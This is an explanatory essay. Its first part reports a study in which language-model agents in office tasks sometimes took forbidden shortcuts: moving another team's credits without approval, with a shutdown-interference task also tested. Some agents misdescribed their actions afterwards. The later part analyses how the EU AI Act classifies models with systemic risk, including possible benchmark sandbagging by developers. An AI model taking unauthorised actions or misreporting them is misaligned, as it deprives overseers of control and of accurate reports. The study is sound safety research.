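*Instrumental Choices* tests whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts in more realistic conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten language models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep an online service running on too small a budget. It can reduce the service's costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it must finish some analyses before a machine is switched off, and could interfere with the shutdown.

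The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools in its environment. Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. Software checked what the agent had changed, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of its reasons.

The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for none. GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend for cyber capability, so a model can evidently be very skilled at a dangerous task and still have little inclination to break the rules in office work.

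The eight versions of each task help to explain when agents take the shortcut:

| Change to the task | Change in the share of runs with a shortcut (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding a threat to the agent's existence to a critical task | −0.5 |
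| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last figure is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Agents mostly stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it no longer helped them, which suggests that usefulness was part of why they took it. But usefulness rarely outweighed a clear prohibition. Agents took the shortcut in only 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure was available. Thorstad's distinction between finding something useful and pursuing it therefore seems to fit most of these models fairly well.

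Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the instrumental convergence thesis. A shortcut that helps with one task needn't be useful for a wide range of final goals, and they found no direct evidence that the agents planned strategically against the users. In most cases the agent tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when it got stuck. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

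The test mainly measures inclination, but ability also affects the results. Agents completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks when the official procedure worked, so they were generally competent. When it was blocked, getting round the obstacle took some skill, so an agent that left the task unfinished may have been honest or may not have found a way round. One recorded run is clearly an honest case. When a budget request was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped, whereas another model, GLM-5.1, took 500 credits from a different team.

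Pressure more than doubled the average score in PropensityBench and made no difference in *Instrumental Choices*, but the two tests applied it under different conditions. In PropensityBench the permitted tool always fails, so an agent under pressure has no legitimate way to finish. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only in versions where the official procedure still worked and the agent had little to gain by breaking the rules. Pressure may matter mainly when the agent has no legitimate way to finish, but neither test varied pressure and the availability of a legitimate option together.

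When the honest route was closed and no pressure was added, agents broke the rules in 18.6 per cent of the tests in PropensityBench and 17.6 per cent of the runs in *Instrumental Choices*. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the closeness of the figures is partly luck. But both figures are many times higher than the 2 per cent that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found when the official procedure was open.

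An agent's inclination to break rules depends partly on the options available to it. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues returned to the three tasks with the most shortcuts and blocked the official procedure again. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, the number fell to 4 of 18. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

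## How European law uses general capability to classify risk

Regulators usually have to decide which AI models need close scrutiny before anyone knows what access people will give them or how they will behave in use. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases that decision mainly on general capability. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

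### From generality to systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Three definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, determine what that means:

- **General-purpose AI model, Article 3(63):** a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems.
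- **High-impact capabilities, Article 3(64):** capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- **Systemic risk, Article 3(65):** a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

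The Act doesn't define "significant generality". The phrase seems to refer to the range of tasks a model can do, so a model could qualify even if it does some of them much better than others.

The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in the strict class if it meets either of two conditions. The first, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators may establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The second, in Article 51(1)(b), is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

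Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of data that a model processes. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since $6\times10^{11}\times1.7\times10^{13}\approx1.02\times10^{25}$. Its developer must then evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

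The Act's recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, contain both sides of the dispute over premise 4. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", which is close to premise 4. *Recital 110* says that risk rises with capability and reach, but also depends on a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether someone could remove its guardrails. None of these other factors affects the presumption at $10^{25}$ operations.

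### Whether high capability is enough

Article 51 requires a model to meet "any" of its conditions, which suggests that high capability alone puts a model in the strict class. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but not sufficient. They argue that one of the most advanced models might pose no systemic risk, for instance because it had near-perfect guardrails. They add that a high capability score doesn't establish the significant impact or the potential to spread that the definition of systemic risk also requires.

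Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has, or will have, high-impact capabilities. The developer may then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That exception would be pointless if high capability and systemic risk were the same thing. But the developer has to prove its case, and if it fails, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Act therefore treats high capability as strong evidence of danger that a developer can rebut.

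Another dispute is over what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If "risk" means a whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose the same kinds of risk. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a broader definition, but they think the Act's wording best fits comparing levels of risk, so that a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others.

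On that reading, the risk is systemic if an attacker's chance of success is 1 per cent with an older model and 10 per cent with the newest. If the chances are 10 and 11 per cent, the risk probably isn't systemic, even though the newest model is slightly more dangerous than in the first case. The comparison measures how much danger the latest models add, which is different from their catastrophic potential.

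### A formula for the most advanced models

Article 51 mentions benchmarks but doesn't name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to use them. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position. It aims only to identify the most capable models, so it leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk.

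They ran 33 language models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a fairly simple programming test

They then extracted the first principal component, which they interpret as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it reduces to

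$$\begin{aligned}\text{Score}={}&2.60\times\text{MMLU-Pro}+3.27\times\text{GPQA-diamond}\\&+2.30\times\text{MATH-level-5}+1.98\times\text{HumanEval}-5.25\end{aligned}$$

A regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

Take a hypothetical language model that gets 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 45 on GPQA-diamond, 55 on MATH-level-5 and 80 on HumanEval. Its score is

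$$1.82+1.47+1.27+1.58-5.25=0.89$$

It therefore falls just short of the threshold. Five more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.05 and put the model in the class with high-impact capabilities. A new ability to break into computer networks would not change the score unless it also improved one of the four results.

The four multipliers differ mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After adjusting for that, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that each benchmark contributes 23 to 26 per cent. The formula is therefore very close to an equally weighted average, which is the kind of measure that premises 3 and 4 are supposed to justify.

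Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks. When they removed any one of the four, about 96 per cent of pairs of models stayed in the same order. This should reassure a regulator who wants to rank models by general capability. But none of the four benchmarks tests a dangerous skill, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

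They also describe a simpler version in which the regulator may weight benchmarks by how important it considers them. It could use this freedom to weight tasks by danger, but it would first have to add tests of dangerous skills. The proposed selection rules make this harder because they favour publicly available benchmarks of general capability, and whoever writes a detailed test of weapons knowledge might have good reason to keep it private.

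### A protein model outside the rules

An AI model that designs proteins and can't use human language couldn't answer any of the questions on the four benchmarks. It would score −5.25, lower than all 33 language models. Random guessing would score higher, because about one guess in ten on MMLU-Pro would be right.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a real model of this kind. ESM3 represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies what she knows about the protein she wants, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the open version of the smallest, while the other two are available only through the developer's service, which includes safety filters.

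Qureshi and colleagues judge the danger using a chain of seven tasks that someone would have to complete to carry out a biological attack. They think ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They describe these ratings as subjective and haven't tested them. They also acknowledge that a single step in the chain covers several large practical obstacles, such as getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection.

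Researchers disagree about how much such tools matter. Qureshi and colleagues report that Peppin and colleagues consider today's biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk. They contrast this view with those of Brent and McKelvey and of Luckey and colleagues, who expect AI tools to significantly help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. These views may not conflict directly, since the latter concern AI tools in general.

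Some of the disagreement could also come from whether people measure the increase in risk in relative or absolute terms. In a model like the earlier seven-step example, raising the chance of success at four steps from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly doubles the chance of completing all seven. But if the other three steps each have only a 0.1 chance of success, the overall chance rises from about 6 in 100,000 to 13 in 100,000. People could describe that increase as a doubling of the risk or as negligible.

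Even if the risk is large, the Act probably doesn't cover ESM3, because only general-purpose models can count as having systemic risk. But the wording is arguable. Qureshi and colleagues point to Recital 98, under which models should count as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. (In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts.) ESM3 could meet that description.

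However, guidelines that the Commission published in 2025 suggest a narrower test. Their indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained using more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and gives it a wider range of capabilities than any other type of output does. The guidelines exclude models trained specifically to play chess or to model physical systems. They aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated" at present.

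Their figure for ESM3's training compute needs correcting, and the correction makes the gap wider. Citing a 2024 paper by Hayes and colleagues, they give $1.07\times10^{24}$ operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and 771 billion tokens of training data. The rule of thumb gives a very different result:

$$6\times(1.4\times10^9)\times(7.71\times10^{11})\approx6.5\times10^{21}$$

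The smallest version would have needed about 165 passes through its training data to reach the larger figure. The version with 98 billion parameters would have needed only about 2.4, so the figure is probably for that version.

If so, the open version is about fifteen times below the guidelines' compute level, whereas Qureshi and colleagues believe it is ten times above. One remedy they propose is to remove the language requirement from the guidelines. That could bring in the largest version, but the open version would still fail the compute requirement. They also suggest a test of generality within a specialised field, which might cover the open version if the Commission also dropped or lowered the compute requirement.

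Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it was general-purpose. This remedy goes further towards the counter-claim because it would remove the requirement that excludes narrow but dangerous models. They call the option robust but expect the legislation to take a long time.

### Thresholds that move

ESM3 falls outside the rules because it is narrow. A language model can fall outside them because other models have overtaken it. High-impact capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, so what counts as high-impact changes whenever those models improve.

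Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their threshold every six months and acknowledge that some models would then fall below it. Nine of their 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. If the regulator instead chose OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference model, the threshold would rise to 2.79 and only two models would meet it. The other seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, even though the models themselves would be unchanged.

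Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". A model can lose its classification even though companies still use it in the same ways and with the same risks. They add that if progress stalled and many models reached a similar level, it would be unclear which were the most advanced.

A relative threshold has some merit because a person who wants help with an attack will usually prefer the best model available, and defences against older models may improve with time. But if the newest models are closely guarded while an older one is free to download, a relative threshold could lift the strict rules from the model that an attacker would find easiest to use.

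The thresholds in OpenAI's safety rules avoid this problem because they are absolute, measured against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. An absolute threshold covers more models every year as weaker developers catch up. Covering them may be expensive, but it isn't a mistake if those models are still dangerous. The harder problem is deciding where danger begins, which requires tests of dangerous skills. A regulator can postpone that decision by using a relative threshold.

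The presumption in Article 51(2) combines an absolute threshold with a relative aim. The threshold of $10^{25}$ operations stays fixed until the European Commission changes it, so the presumption still applies to a model after a more advanced rival appears. But the Commission explains that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

A fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger either. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as one that needed $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would need only about $1.1\times10^{24}$ in 2026, so the presumption wouldn't apply to it. Raising the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models would let more such models escape the presumption, and lowering it would bring in many models that are far from the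 most advanced.

### A cheap first filter

The best defence of the Act's approach is that general capability only has to show which models need closer examination. Compute is especially convenient for this because developers plan it in advance. Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers can therefore know whether a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it. No test of a dangerous skill can give a result that early, because the finished model doesn't exist yet.

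Hacker and colleagues accept that limits based on compute, benchmarks or company size can be useful. Such limits give developers a clear rule, spare small companies disproportionate costs and let regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of risk. Hacker and colleagues object only to treating such a limit as a definition of the risk, and want the Act to state separately what systemic risk is and which models must meet the strict rules.

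Benchmarks can serve as a filter after training. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose starting with MMLU-Pro, which most developers already run. Models that score below 65 per cent would need no further testing. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that did well enough would go on to the remaining tests, which could include expensive tests of long programming tasks. Of the 33 models, the first step alone would have excluded 19 and kept all nine that scored at least as high as GPT-4o.

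DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model among the 19, scored −2.66, below much weaker models. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before answering. They present the exercise as a proof of concept and say that a real version would need much more care. A filter of this kind can easily miss a capable model if the test is badly run.

A developer might also want its model to score badly to avoid the strict rules. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers' concern for their reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They also recommend that the regulator's result count if the regulator gets much better performance from the model using the same methods.

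Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a filter than selecting a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary testing and can argue for an exception, but nobody may look at a missed model again. General capability seems a reasonable filter for language models, because those with the most worrying skills have mostly been among the most capable overall. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Claude Mythos, whose skill in cybersecurity seems to come from a broader ability to understand and change complex software. But a filter based on language benchmarks would miss every dangerous protein model.

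European regulators use general capability to decide which developers must look for dangers, and then consider specific risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists four systemic risks that developers in the strict class should address as a starting point: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

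The Commission can also correct the filter by designating a model under Article 51(1)(b). Annex XIII, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria. Some concern the model itself, such as its parameters, training data, compute and types of input and output (for example, biological sequences). Others concern its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The law presumes that a model has a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Access can therefore affect a model's classification, although the compute threshold doesn't measure it.

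Designation could cover a language model that was trained on relatively little compute but has unusual skills or very many users. It could also keep a model in the strict class after others have overtaken it, if its reach were large enough. But designation applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to interpret "significant generality" broadly before it could designate ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, and would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines.

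A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that may need designation. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has held its first meeting. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies in late August for information about their safety and security measures, and was reviewing their replies in October. The requests don't imply that any company has broken the rules. As of October 2026, there was no public record of a designation under Annex XIII or of the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish.
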